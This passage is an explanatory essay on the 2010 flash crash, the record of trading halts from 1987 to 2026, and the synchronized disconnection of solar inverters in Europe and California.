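The program's sales climb towards 1,957 contracts a minute, although other investors are trading no more than before. Each contract it sells adds six contracts to the volume, so it sells another 0.54 in the next minute, a gain of 0.54. Without the resales, the gain would be only 0.09, and sales would level off at 989 a minute. With eleven resales per contract, the gain would be 1.08, and sales would keep growing until the program had sold everything. The gain describes the speed of selling, while how far the price falls depends on how many buyers are left.

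### From 14:32 to the five-second pause

At first the market absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders and long-term investors bought some of the contracts. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling stocks or shares in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This passed the selling on to the stock market, as index arbitrage had done in 1987. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, more than seven times the most that the high-frequency traders ever held. Traders who probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the excess.

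The high-frequency traders then also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the official report attributed the next part of the fall to the combined selling by the program, the high-frequency traders and others. The E-mini lost about 3 percent in the four minutes from 14:41.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders traded largely with one another. Between 14:45:13 and 14:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program's nine percent rule called for about 2,400 new sales in response to this trading alone, about twelve times the number of contracts the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

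By 14:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The program alone had sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute since 14:32.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are threshold rules that sell once the price falls to a set level. One stop order can lower the price enough to set off the next. The safeguard acts when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Prices steadied and soon began to rise.

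CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to enter orders. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the recovery, based on evidence about the public data feed that they call preliminary. From about the start of the crash, the feed reported SPY trades with growing delays, so traders who relied on it saw old prices mixed with new ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices conflicted, then returned when they could tell which ones were old. But the labels appeared shortly after the pause, so the timing does not show which explanation is right, and the pause may have helped the feed to catch up.

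### Stocks that traded at a cent

While the E-mini recovered, many individual stocks and funds kept falling. Many of the automatic traders that normally bought and sold them followed their own safety rules and stopped when prices moved beyond a set limit or their data looked wrong, so that staff could check what was happening. Some resumed with smaller orders, and others stayed out of the market.

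As buyers withdrew, each remaining sale lowered the price more. Suppose buyers want 100 shares at each cent below the current price. An order to sell 1,000 shares then lowers the price by 10 cents. If nine in ten of those buyers leave, the same order lowers it by a dollar. Each fall in price also set off more stop orders from ordinary investors.

Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 14:46, at one cent at 14:49 and at $39.51 by 14:50. Apple shares, which normally traded for a few hundred dollars, briefly sold for almost $100,000. Such prices were possible because of stub quotes, which are offers to buy at a cent or to sell at an extremely high price. Market makers that were required to quote prices at all times used stub quotes to meet that requirement and did not expect anyone to accept them. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and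 funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 14:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The evidence for this second stage is weaker than for the first. The finance professor Jayanth Varma complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) that the official report relied heavily on interviews with market makers. Most of its data on individual stocks came at intervals of a minute or longer. If a stock lost its buyers and fell within the same minute, such data can't show which happened first.

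### Whether one order was enough

CME Group disputed the importance of Waddell & Reed's order the day after the report appeared. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume in the E-mini, and the company sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the worst three and a half minutes, it accounted for less than 5 percent of all sales.

These figures do not rule out the order as a cause of the crash. The program followed the previous minute's volume, so its share fell whenever trading sped up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 percent of the earlier minute is only 4.5 percent of the later one. As with portfolio insurance, the program's share of total volume is a poor measure of its pressure on prices, because much of that volume was reselling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 14:45, roughly equal to the entire gap between long-term selling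 and buying before the crash.

Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program was too passive to push prices down because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. In reply, Kirilenko and colleagues cite research by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had Waddell & Reed's trading data. Half of the firm's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

Varma called the volume feedback "pure speculation" and asked for a model that could demonstrate it. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, maintained that trading between high-frequency traders did speed up the program. The program sold its first 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes and the other 40,000 in about seven, roughly twice as many a minute. But it sold fastest after the low, when prices were recovering, so the speed of selling cannot explain the crash without the loss of buyers.

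Aldrich and colleagues later built a simulation in which a large sell order in a stressed market produces a similar crash. Crashes become more likely the more that fast traders who take up other people's orders outnumber long-term investors. The simulation shows that the official explanation is possible, but not that resales sped up the program on 6 May. Aldrich and colleagues also compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. The market was under similar stress, and the price followed a similar path over the same hour, but it did not suddenly plunge. Stress and heavy message traffic were therefore not enough by themselves to cause a crash.

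The order's size also leaves its role in the crash unclear. Nautilus' *Why the Cause of the 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015) describes it as large but "basically unremarkable", since Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. It was still the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. Its speed was more unusual. According to the official report, the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using programs that took price and time into account. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts a fall of only 0.61 percent from the order, compared with the 5.12 percent observed. They suggest that fast selling may have increased the order's effect.

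*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers a further explanation for the difference, with suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the E-mini and the stock market broke down. Without arbitrageurs to pass its sales on to New York, Waddell & Reed had to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone, which made its sales very expensive. On 19 October 1987, delays in New York's order system had similarly driven off the arbitrageurs who were buying futures.

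### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, at the request of the US Department of Justice. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. He had placed large sell orders above the market price, where nobody would immediately buy, to give the impression that heavy selling was coming. The authorities alleged that this had contributed to the flash crash.

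In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a proposed settlement with the CFTC (2016) included more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* lists among his violations successful manipulation of the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. The manipulation that day does not by itself show that he caused the crash, and there was no comparable collapse on the other days.

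Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini's waiting orders millisecond by millisecond. In the hour before the crash, sell orders well above the market price increased substantially, which is consistent with the charges against Sarao. But across a range of days, distant orders had little or no relation to later prices. They concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, though they could not rule out that some programs treated the distant orders as a warning and stopped buying. Sarao's orders therefore help to explain, at most, why buyers were scarce before 14:41. Waddell & Reed's program explains the timing of the surge in selling much better. Neither explains why individual stocks fell to a cent after the E-mini had begun to recover.

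### How alike the programs were

Outside researchers have not seen the code of the programs that traded that day, so they can judge how similar the programs were only from how they traded. The high-frequency accounts probably ran very different software, but all of them kept their holdings small. If 16 accounts shared 4,000 contracts equally, each would hold 250, worth about $14 million. A limit on holdings protects a firm from a sudden loss. But when one large seller keeps selling, all the firms approach their limits at the same time, and each then needs someone else to buy.

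The high-frequency traders did not have to change their behaviour for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in these traders' holdings with price changes, second by second. On ordinary days the traders tended to buy in seconds when the price rose and sell in seconds when it fell, and this pattern held during the crash. Slower middlemen usually did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash. Prices and holdings affect each other, so these comparisons cannot show how much the high-frequency traders added to the fall.

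In an earlier draft (2011), Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by their response to the selling. Kyle thought in 2014 that these traders' holdings were too small either to cause the crash or to prevent it. The two conclusions are compatible, because sixteen accounts that could hold 4,000 contracts could not absorb a gap of 30,000, but their sale of 2,000 contracts could still hurt a market that was running out of buyers.

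The other common practice was to stop trading when prices or data looked wrong. This is sensible for a single firm, because a program that trades on false prices can lose a lot of money in minutes. In May 2010 the sudden fall in the E-mini was almost a common trigger, making many separate programs stop at about the same time. Feedback also played a part, because their withdrawal lowered prices further, which led other programs to stop. Differences in code offered little protection when the limits were alike. The market needed some buyers whose limits were much larger, or who could decide within seconds that a share priced at a cent was a bargain.

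### Later sudden moves

Other markets have had similar episodes, though none fits the 2010 pattern completely. On 15 October 2014, US Treasury bond prices jumped and fell back within about twelve minutes. Prices rose first, so a large seller could not have started the move. The official inquiry found no single cause, and Kyle and Obizhaeva could not apply their formula because nobody has published the size of any orders that set it off. As in 2010, few orders were waiting in the market, but there was no known equivalent of Waddell & Reed's program.

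Sterling fell by about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading on 7 October 2016, when few dealers were active, and soon recovered much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, found several contributing causes. It thought that brief pauses in sterling futures trading, meant as a safeguard, may have worsened the fall, because some programs in the currency market relied on futures prices and stopped trading without them.

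US stock index futures dropped when overnight trading opened on 5 December 2018. As investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) reports, the Chicago exchange imposed several ten-second pauses, during which it accepted orders with a price limit and rejected market orders. The exchange said the pauses had prevented a steeper fall. In 2010, by contrast, prices began to recover after a single five-second pause.

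## Trading halts since 1988 and what they have achieved

The five-second pause of 2010 was similar to, but smaller in scale than, the market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, that American exchanges adopted after the 1987 crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended them in January 1988. A halt would give clearinghouses time to collect margin and check that every firm could pay. Traders could find out what was happening, and exchanges could publish the orders they could not match, which might attract buyers. A known limit would also make it harder for investors such as the portfolio insurers to believe they could always sell huge amounts quickly.

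A halt interrupts the feedback between falling prices and selling, but it does not change anyone's selling rule. A portfolio insurer whose formula calls for a sale still wants to sell when trading resumes. Those sales trigger less further selling than before only if slower investors have used the halt to decide to buy.

The task force accepted that halts could trap investors and disrupt hedging, but it preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". In October 1987, jammed order systems and improvised suspensions had repeatedly stopped trading. The task force also wanted stocks, options and futures to halt together, because a stoppage in one market could deprive the others of buyers, as the DOT delays had done.

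### The American rules

The first rules, approved in October 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those falls were then about 12 and 19 percent of the index, but by July 1996 share prices had risen and the same falls were only 4.5 and 7 percent. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997, and to 10, 20 and 30 percent in 1998. In the flash crash of 2010 the Dow was down about 9 percent at its lowest, which was less than the 10 percent needed for a market-wide halt. The exchanges lowered the thresholds in 2012 and switched from the Dow to the broader S&P 500.

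| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day.

Individual stocks also have price bands. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the bands permanent, says they replaced simpler single-stock halts that exchanges had tried after the flash crash. For large companies and actively traded funds, the band for most of the day is 5 percent either side of a reference price, which follows the average price over the last five minutes. If a stock has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the lowest offer falls to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the stock halts for at least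 five minutes and can then reopen at a new price. Under this rule, Accenture could not have dropped to a cent within minutes.

### Why a halt might draw prices towards it

A halt is itself a rule with a publicly known threshold. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that this could make falls worse. An investor with a lot to sell would normally spread the sales over time, but may be unable to sell at all if trading halts first. When a halt looks likely, the investor therefore sells sooner than would otherwise be sensible, and prices swing more. In a version of the model with two linked markets that halt together, some traders move from the main market to the smaller one, where prices then swing more.

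Economists use the term "magnet effect" for cases where fear of a trading halt makes the halt more likely. Suppose that selling in response to falling prices normally has a gain of 0.2. With the market down 5 percent, a new shock of 1 percent takes the total fall to 6.25 percent. If fear of a halt at 7 percent raises the gain to 0.75, the same shock would produce a further fall of 4 percent, enough to trigger the halt. Without that fear, the market would have stopped at 6.25 percent.

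Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Some investors in the model are optimistic and borrow to buy more stock, while others are pessimistic. When the market is open, the optimists can make sure they are able to repay their debts by selling a little whenever prices fall. They can't do this during a halt, so they have to sell the stock they bought with borrowed money before it begins, and the price at the threshold falls to what the pessimists are willing to pay. Because investors foresee this, prices become much more volatile as they near the threshold. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) had concluded that having a halt rule makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

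In the model, whether a halt helps or harms overall depends on why people trade, according to the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt hurts investors who need to trade to share risk, but it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt has a weaker pull if it responds to volatility instead of a fixed price level.

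### October 1997

The first market-wide halt came on 27 October 1997, when a financial crisis in Asia led investors to sell American stocks. By 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, the threshold for a halt, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. This set off a second halt, which closed the market half an hour early.

The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) found mixed evidence that the first threshold for a halt pulled prices towards it. SEC staff interviewed the most active firms and compared how fast prices fell at different times. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the threshold, then recovered about 70 points, and there was no rush of trading just before the halt.

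The evidence for the second threshold is stronger.

| Time on 27 October 1997 | Average fall in S&P 500 stocks per minute | Average trading cost measure, NYSE stocks in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% | 10.6 cents a share |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03% | 12.9 cents a share |
| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10% | 18.1 cents a share |

The cost measure is the effective spread, which is twice the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best buying and selling offers. It rises when buyers and sellers are scarce. Almost all the firms said the second threshold had a strong pull on prices, because reaching it would end trading for the day. Some selling may have moved to the futures market, where investors could trade faster in the time left. But prices did not fall steadily faster as they neared the threshold, and the SEC staff thought one event could not settle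 whether the threshold had pulled prices down.

Firms that used quantitative models to trade baskets of stocks told the staff that the approaching halt had not made them sell more or faster. Their models did not factor it in. An automatic system speeds up its selling before a halt only if its designers included the halt in its rules or it has learned to predict one.

The first halt did little good or harm. Few stocks had large unmatched orders to publish, and no firm reported a shortage of cash. Most trading staff just waited. The Dow had fallen only 4.54 percent at that point, which was less severe than the emergencies the task force had in mind. It fell further the next morning, then rallied to close up 4.7 percent. The SEC told Congress in 1998 that "markets operate best when they are open" and that halts should be kept for rare cases of overload.

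### August 2015: single-stock halts and funds

On 24 August 2015, price bands on individual securities made funds that held many of them harder to price. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, is a portfolio whose shares trade like a stock. Arbitrageurs normally keep the share price close to the value of the fund's holdings, but to do this they need to know what the holdings are worth.

Stocks fell sharply at the opening after losses in China. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the stocks held by ETFs did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. The prices of many funds then fell much further than their holdings justified. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. The S&P 500 fell by less than 6 percent, so there was no market-wide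 halt.

Rules for reopening probably added to the repeated halts. Exchanges limited how far a fund's reopening price could be from its last price before the halt. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that these limits left some orders unfilled. A fund could therefore reopen at a price that was still too low or too high, move quickly towards its real value and trigger another halt.

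The missing stock prices do not explain all of the volatility, because the large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, counted halts in 302 of 1,569 ETFs. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to halt as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to halt as the quarter that lost the fewest. Funds whose prices normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to halt as those that followed it least, perhaps because investors in a hurry to leave the stock market sold them first. Heavy selling and a lack of buyers were thus partly responsible for the halts, which then caused further trouble.

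In January 2017 the SEC (2017) approved a change that keeps a halted security closed until its main exchange reopens it, so that other exchanges no longer restart trading without a reliable price.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide trading halts on the first trading day of 2016. A fall of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. On both 4 and 7 January, the index fell 5 percent, trading stopped, and soon after it resumed the loss reached 7 percent. The second time, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators then withdrew the rule. Chen told MIT Sloan that the rule was "clearly not a successful experiment".

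*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, concluded that the halts had failed and that their effects had spread between the two classes of shares that Chinese companies issue. The thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, prices had to fall only 2 more percentage points before trading would stop until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to sell at once. In New York in 1997, the gap had been less than 3 points. The current American rule leaves a gap of 6 points, and the second halt also lasts only 15 minutes.

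### March 2020

The 7 percent rule first halted the market when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States, and it did so four times in eight trading days.

| Date in 2020 | Start of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

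The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator studied these halts with advice from large trading firms. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that all of the more than 9,000 listed securities halted on time, and that every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-by-second price swings soon fell to the level of other days in that turbulent spring. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together had about as much trading as a normal opening in January. Trading was more concentrated in the reopening auctions, where the five most active firms took a larger share than in the openings.

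The working group found no sign that the 7 percent threshold had pulled the index towards it. It noted that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching 7, and that on the other days it fell well past 7 after trading resumed but never reached 13. This evidence is weak, because a fall that continues after a halt does not show whether investors had hurried to sell before it. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, including one within about a second on 16 March, which left investors little time to sell before trading stopped.

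Only 18 March offers a reasonable test. Prices began to drop at about 10:45 a.m. and took two hours to reach the threshold. In the last few minutes before the halt, the quantity on offer at the best prices was similar to January's in most groups of securities, so buyers had apparently not withdrawn. But the statistical analysis by Chen and colleagues supports their model's prediction that trading and volatility increase near a threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, studied what happened afterwards and found that, on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. These findings are compatible, because the prospect of a halt could speed up selling even if the halt itself then calms the market.

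### Judging halts without a comparison

Nobody can observe how a day with a halt would have gone without one. On 18 March, the market might have calmed down anyway, as it did after the 6 percent fall a week earlier. The same difficulty affects tests of whether prices are pulled toward the halt threshold. Prices usually swing more after a large fall, so unusual volatility at 6 percent could come from the bad news itself. The evidence is also limited because the S&P 500 has dropped 7 percent below the previous day's close only 16 times since 1962, and the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily during the four halts of 2020. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes halts as the standard remedy when investors rush to sell because others are selling, but also as poorly understood.

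The cases still suggest that a halt is more likely to help when it covers linked markets together. In 2015 many funds traded while the stocks they held did not, and the funds' prices diverged from the value of those stocks. In March 2020 stocks and options halted together, and futures followed about a minute later, after staff in Chicago stopped them by hand. Coordination was poorer before the stock market opened. Futures could fall no more than 5 percent overnight, and they reached that limit on three of the four days with halts, so traders could not use them to judge how much lower stocks would open. The Chicago exchange has since widened the limit to 7 percent. After a 7 or 13 percent halt, it also reopens futures five minutes before stocks, to give buyers a price to go by.

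For a halt to work, there must also be buyers who need time to respond. The auctions of March 2020 suggest that such buyers existed then, but the 1997 halt gave buyers little information, and several active firms saw buyers withdraw after it. The failures of 1997 and 2016 suggest that investors also should not have to fear that trading will stop again soon after it resumes and lock them in for the rest of the day.

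### Near-continuous trading in 2026

The market-wide thresholds have not changed since 2012. An exchange filing that the SEC published in March 2026 only moved the text to a new rule. Trading hours, however, have grown longer. The SEC approved Nasdaq's plan for 23-hour trading on 10 April 2026, according to Troutman's *Nasdaq 23-Hour Equity Trading Proposal Approved by SEC* (2026). On 6 December, Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and others began overnight trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., as Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026) reports. These markets now close for only an hour a day during the trading week.

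The SEC has also approved price bands for the overnight session. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* explains that each exchange calculates the bands for the stocks it lists. The exchanges argued that the risk of a sudden move like the flash crash may be greater at night. They expected these bands to take effect on 6 December too.

The 7, 13 and 20 percent halts do not apply at night, because the system that triggers them follows the S&P 500 only from 9:30 a.m. Futures have their own overnight limits. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, had already proposed extending coordinated halts for stocks and futures to the hours before the opening. Overnight trading through brokers and banks made up 0.8 percent of the total in the second quarter of 2026. With so few buyers, a moderate sale could push a stock to the lower limit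 of its price band. The band would prevent a trade at one cent, but many investors who might buy at a low price would be asleep.

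## Solar inverters and other equipment with identical disconnection settings, 2011 to 2026

By 2011, hundreds of thousands of solar plants in Europe each had to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A trading halt is meant to stop everyone at the same threshold, but nobody had planned for the solar plants to act together.

Solar panels produce direct current, which flows in one direction. An inverter converts it into alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, in step with the grid. The inverter's settings determine when the plant disconnects. Grid frequency, normally 50 Hz in Europe, rises when power plants generate more than customers use and falls when they generate less.

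### A rule for a few small plants

Michael Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, traces the German rule that plants switch off at 50.2 Hz to requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 for the low-voltage network, the local wires that supply homes. At that frequency the grid has too much power, so a plant that switches off helps to correct the surplus. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the engineering firm DNV, describes the rule as appropriate in itself because it limited the surplus until large power stations could adjust. When the rule was introduced, solar power was a negligible part of the German supply. By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, some 70 percent of it on the low-voltage network. Up to 14 GW could switch off at 50.2 Hz, though the European grid is built to survive a sudden loss of only 3 GW.

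Other countries had similar rules. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), from the association of European transmission operators, roughly estimates that continental Europe had 35 GW of small plants with unsuitable settings at the end of 2010. They would not all have switched off at once. Italy's 11.5 GW, for example, could disconnect when the frequency rose to 50.3 Hz or fell to 49.7 Hz. The figures are also for capacity, which solar output rarely reaches across a whole continent. But disconnecting the German plants alone could remove more than four times the 3 GW limit.

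Suppose a surplus of 2 GW raises the frequency to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, and plants producing 14 GW switch off, leaving a shortage of 12 GW. The response counters the surplus but is seven times as large. If the frequency then recovers and all the plants reconnect together, they create a new surplus and switch off again, which DNV calls the yo-yo effect.

DNV argues that connecting real inverters to a simulated grid would have revealed the problem in advance, which tests of single inverters could not have done.

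### How likely 50.2 Hz was in daylight

ENTSO-E saw no severe risk in normal operation. The failure of a cable exporting 2,000 MW, the largest sudden loss of demand that grid operators planned for, had raised the frequency by at most about 0.135 Hz. The frequency also rose when many generators started or stopped together to follow market schedules. Just before midnight on 13 December 2011, it climbed from 50.05 to 50.16 Hz in about half an hour. Together, the two effects could push the frequency above 50.2 Hz, but the rises from market schedules came mainly in the early morning and evening.

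A more serious danger was that the grid might split into parts, some with too much power and others with too little. This happened on 28 September 2003, when Italy lost its connections to the rest of Europe and blacked out, and on 4 November 2006, when the continental grid broke into three. Both times, the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz in the parts with too much power. In 2006, wind farms switched off and reconnected around that frequency without coordination, which brought some areas close to collapse.

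ENTSO-E wrote in 2012 that the 2006 split of Europe's grid would have ended in a total blackout if Europe had already had its 2012 solar capacity. But that split happened at night, so the warning applies only to a similar split on a sunny day.

### The German retrofit

German network operators and the solar industry commissioned a study of possible repairs. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) recommended changing about 315,000 systems that had started operating since September 2005 and could each produce more than 10 kilowatts in full sun (10 kWp). Together, these systems had a capacity of about 9 GW. Small rooftop systems on single-family homes were exempt.

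The preferred repair was to make inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. For about two thirds of the retrofit, the study proposed a simpler change. Installers would set new shut-off frequencies, spread at random according to the type of inverter.

In a standard version of gradual reduction, a plant's output falls by 4 percent for each 0.1 Hz above 50.2 Hz, so it would reach zero after a rise of 2.5 Hz, which is 5 percent of 50 Hz. For 14 GW of solar output, the table compares this method with the original rule and with shut-off points spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 Hz.

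| Frequency | Output lost, original rule | Output lost, gradual reduction | Output lost, spread shut-off points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.19 Hz | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50.3 Hz | 14 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 50.5 Hz | 14 GW | 1.7 GW | 4.2 GW |
| 50.7 Hz | 14 GW | 2.8 GW | 7 GW |

If nothing else on the grid responded, a 2 GW surplus would disappear at about 50.34 Hz with spread shut-off points, or 50.56 Hz with gradual reduction. Varied thresholds work better here than in the numerical example at the start because each shutdown removes part of the surplus, and the remaining plants stay connected once it is gone. In the earlier example, each trip raised the level and set off more trips.

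An ordinance requiring the changes took effect on 26 July 2012 and set a deadline of 31 December 2014. Local network companies had to arrange the work. Customers paid for it through network charges and the renewable energy levy. Plant owners paid nothing, but they could lose their subsidised price if they refused to cooperate. The study had estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, plus administration.

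The deadline was unrealistic because by 2012 the estimate had grown to 400,000 systems, and installers could change at most about 11,000 a month. The work would take three years at that rate, and it started only towards the end of 2012. According to pv magazine, about half the systems were finished by August 2014, after delays caused by the number of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers involved.

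*Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018), a study for the German economy ministry, reported that the 50.2 Hz programme was complete and had covered about 500,000 plants with 14.5 GW of capacity. Germany's remaining low-voltage plants with risky settings could supply at most 2.65 to 3.35 GW, compared with ENTSO-E's target of 3.16 GW. The range was wide because nobody had reliable information on some plants' settings. It was also unclear how well the random shut-off points would work, because the rules did not specify how quickly plants using them had to respond.

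The feared collapse did not happen, though this does not prove that the retrofit prevented it, because the danger required high frequency and strong sunshine at the same time. But German solar capacity passed 100 GW in 2024, and if new plants had kept the old rule, far more than 14 GW could have switched off together. pv Europe's *Fact check*, which largely presents the solar industry's view, says that new German plants since 2012 have reduced their output gradually at high frequency, and that similar behaviour later became mandatory across the European Union. A plant that has switched off must also wait until the grid has been stable for at least a minute, then increase its output by only 10 percent of capacity a minute, which prevents the yo-yo effect.

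### The 49.5 Hz problem

Many wind, biomass, hydroelectric and combined heat and power plants were set to disconnect when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. In principle this was more dangerous than disconnecting at 50.2 Hz, because power is already short when the frequency is low, and each plant that disconnects makes the shortage worse. Disconnections at 50.2 Hz counteracted a surplus of power, but removed too much generation.

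From 2015 Germany ran a second programme for about 19,600 of these plants, with 47.6 GW of capacity. By the end of 2018, at most about 1.2 GW of risky capacity remained, slightly below ENTSO-E's target of 1.3 GW. Only Germany and Italy had carried out large retrofits by then. Operators in France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait until old equipment wore out. Continental Europe still had about 13 GW set to disconnect at 49.5 Hz.

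Döring and colleagues simulated the sudden loss of 3 GW in each hour of a year, starting from a slightly low frequency of 49.9 Hz. In 341 of those hours, on 70 different days, the frequency fell below 49.0 Hz, where operators start to cut off customers. Most of these hours were during the day on weekends and holidays, when solar output was high and demand was low.

The simulation also showed that a small, sensitive group of plants could cause a much larger group to disconnect. About 3 GW of plants outside Germany had thresholds between 49.5 and 49.8 Hz. When they disconnected, they brought the frequency down to 49.5 Hz, where the 13 GW group disconnected too. Changing the settings of only the 3 GW group would have kept the frequency above 49.0 Hz in every hour. Keeping an extra 500 MW of generation ready to respond reduced the number of dangerous hours to about 30 a year, and an extra 1,000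 MW reduced it to zero.

In the year of data that Döring and colleagues used, the sudden loss of 2 GW of demand took the frequency past 50.2 Hz in almost 400 hours. All were at night, and the grid could cope because no more than 650 MW of generation switched off. They also constructed an extreme case with strong sun and low demand, which never occurred in that year's data. Almost 6 GW switched off at 50.2 Hz, and the frequency then fell below 49.8 Hz, where other plants began to disconnect. Within twelve seconds of the first disturbance, the frequency was below 49.5 Hz, and the loss of generation grew to almost 17 GW.

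In 2018, they expected the number of plants with old settings to fall steadily between 2020 and 2030 as owners replaced equipment. They also recommended regular checks, because an operator cannot tell how much power might be lost at once without knowing the settings in use.

### Misread frequency and other trips in the United States

In California, inverters disconnected together without any dangerous change in frequency. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned under a group of transmission lines east of Los Angeles and caused 15 short circuits. At 11:45 a.m., one of these short circuits led to the loss of 1,178 MW of solar output, although it lasted only about 0.04 seconds and did not cut any solar plant off from the grid.

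According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), about 700 MW of solar generation disconnected because inverters calculated that the grid frequency had fallen below 57 Hz. American grids run at 60 Hz, and the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. A short circuit had distorted the voltage wave and suddenly shifted its timing, which caused the inverters to calculate the frequency incorrectly.

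One cycle takes 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 milliseconds at 57 Hz, so a shift of less than a millisecond could make an inverter that timed a single cycle measure 57 Hz. The inverters tripped after 10 milliseconds below 57 Hz, which is less than one cycle. Manufacturers had chosen this setting partly because they misunderstood a table in a NERC standard. The table listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz, which they read as an order to disconnect, but NERC had meant only to allow disconnection.

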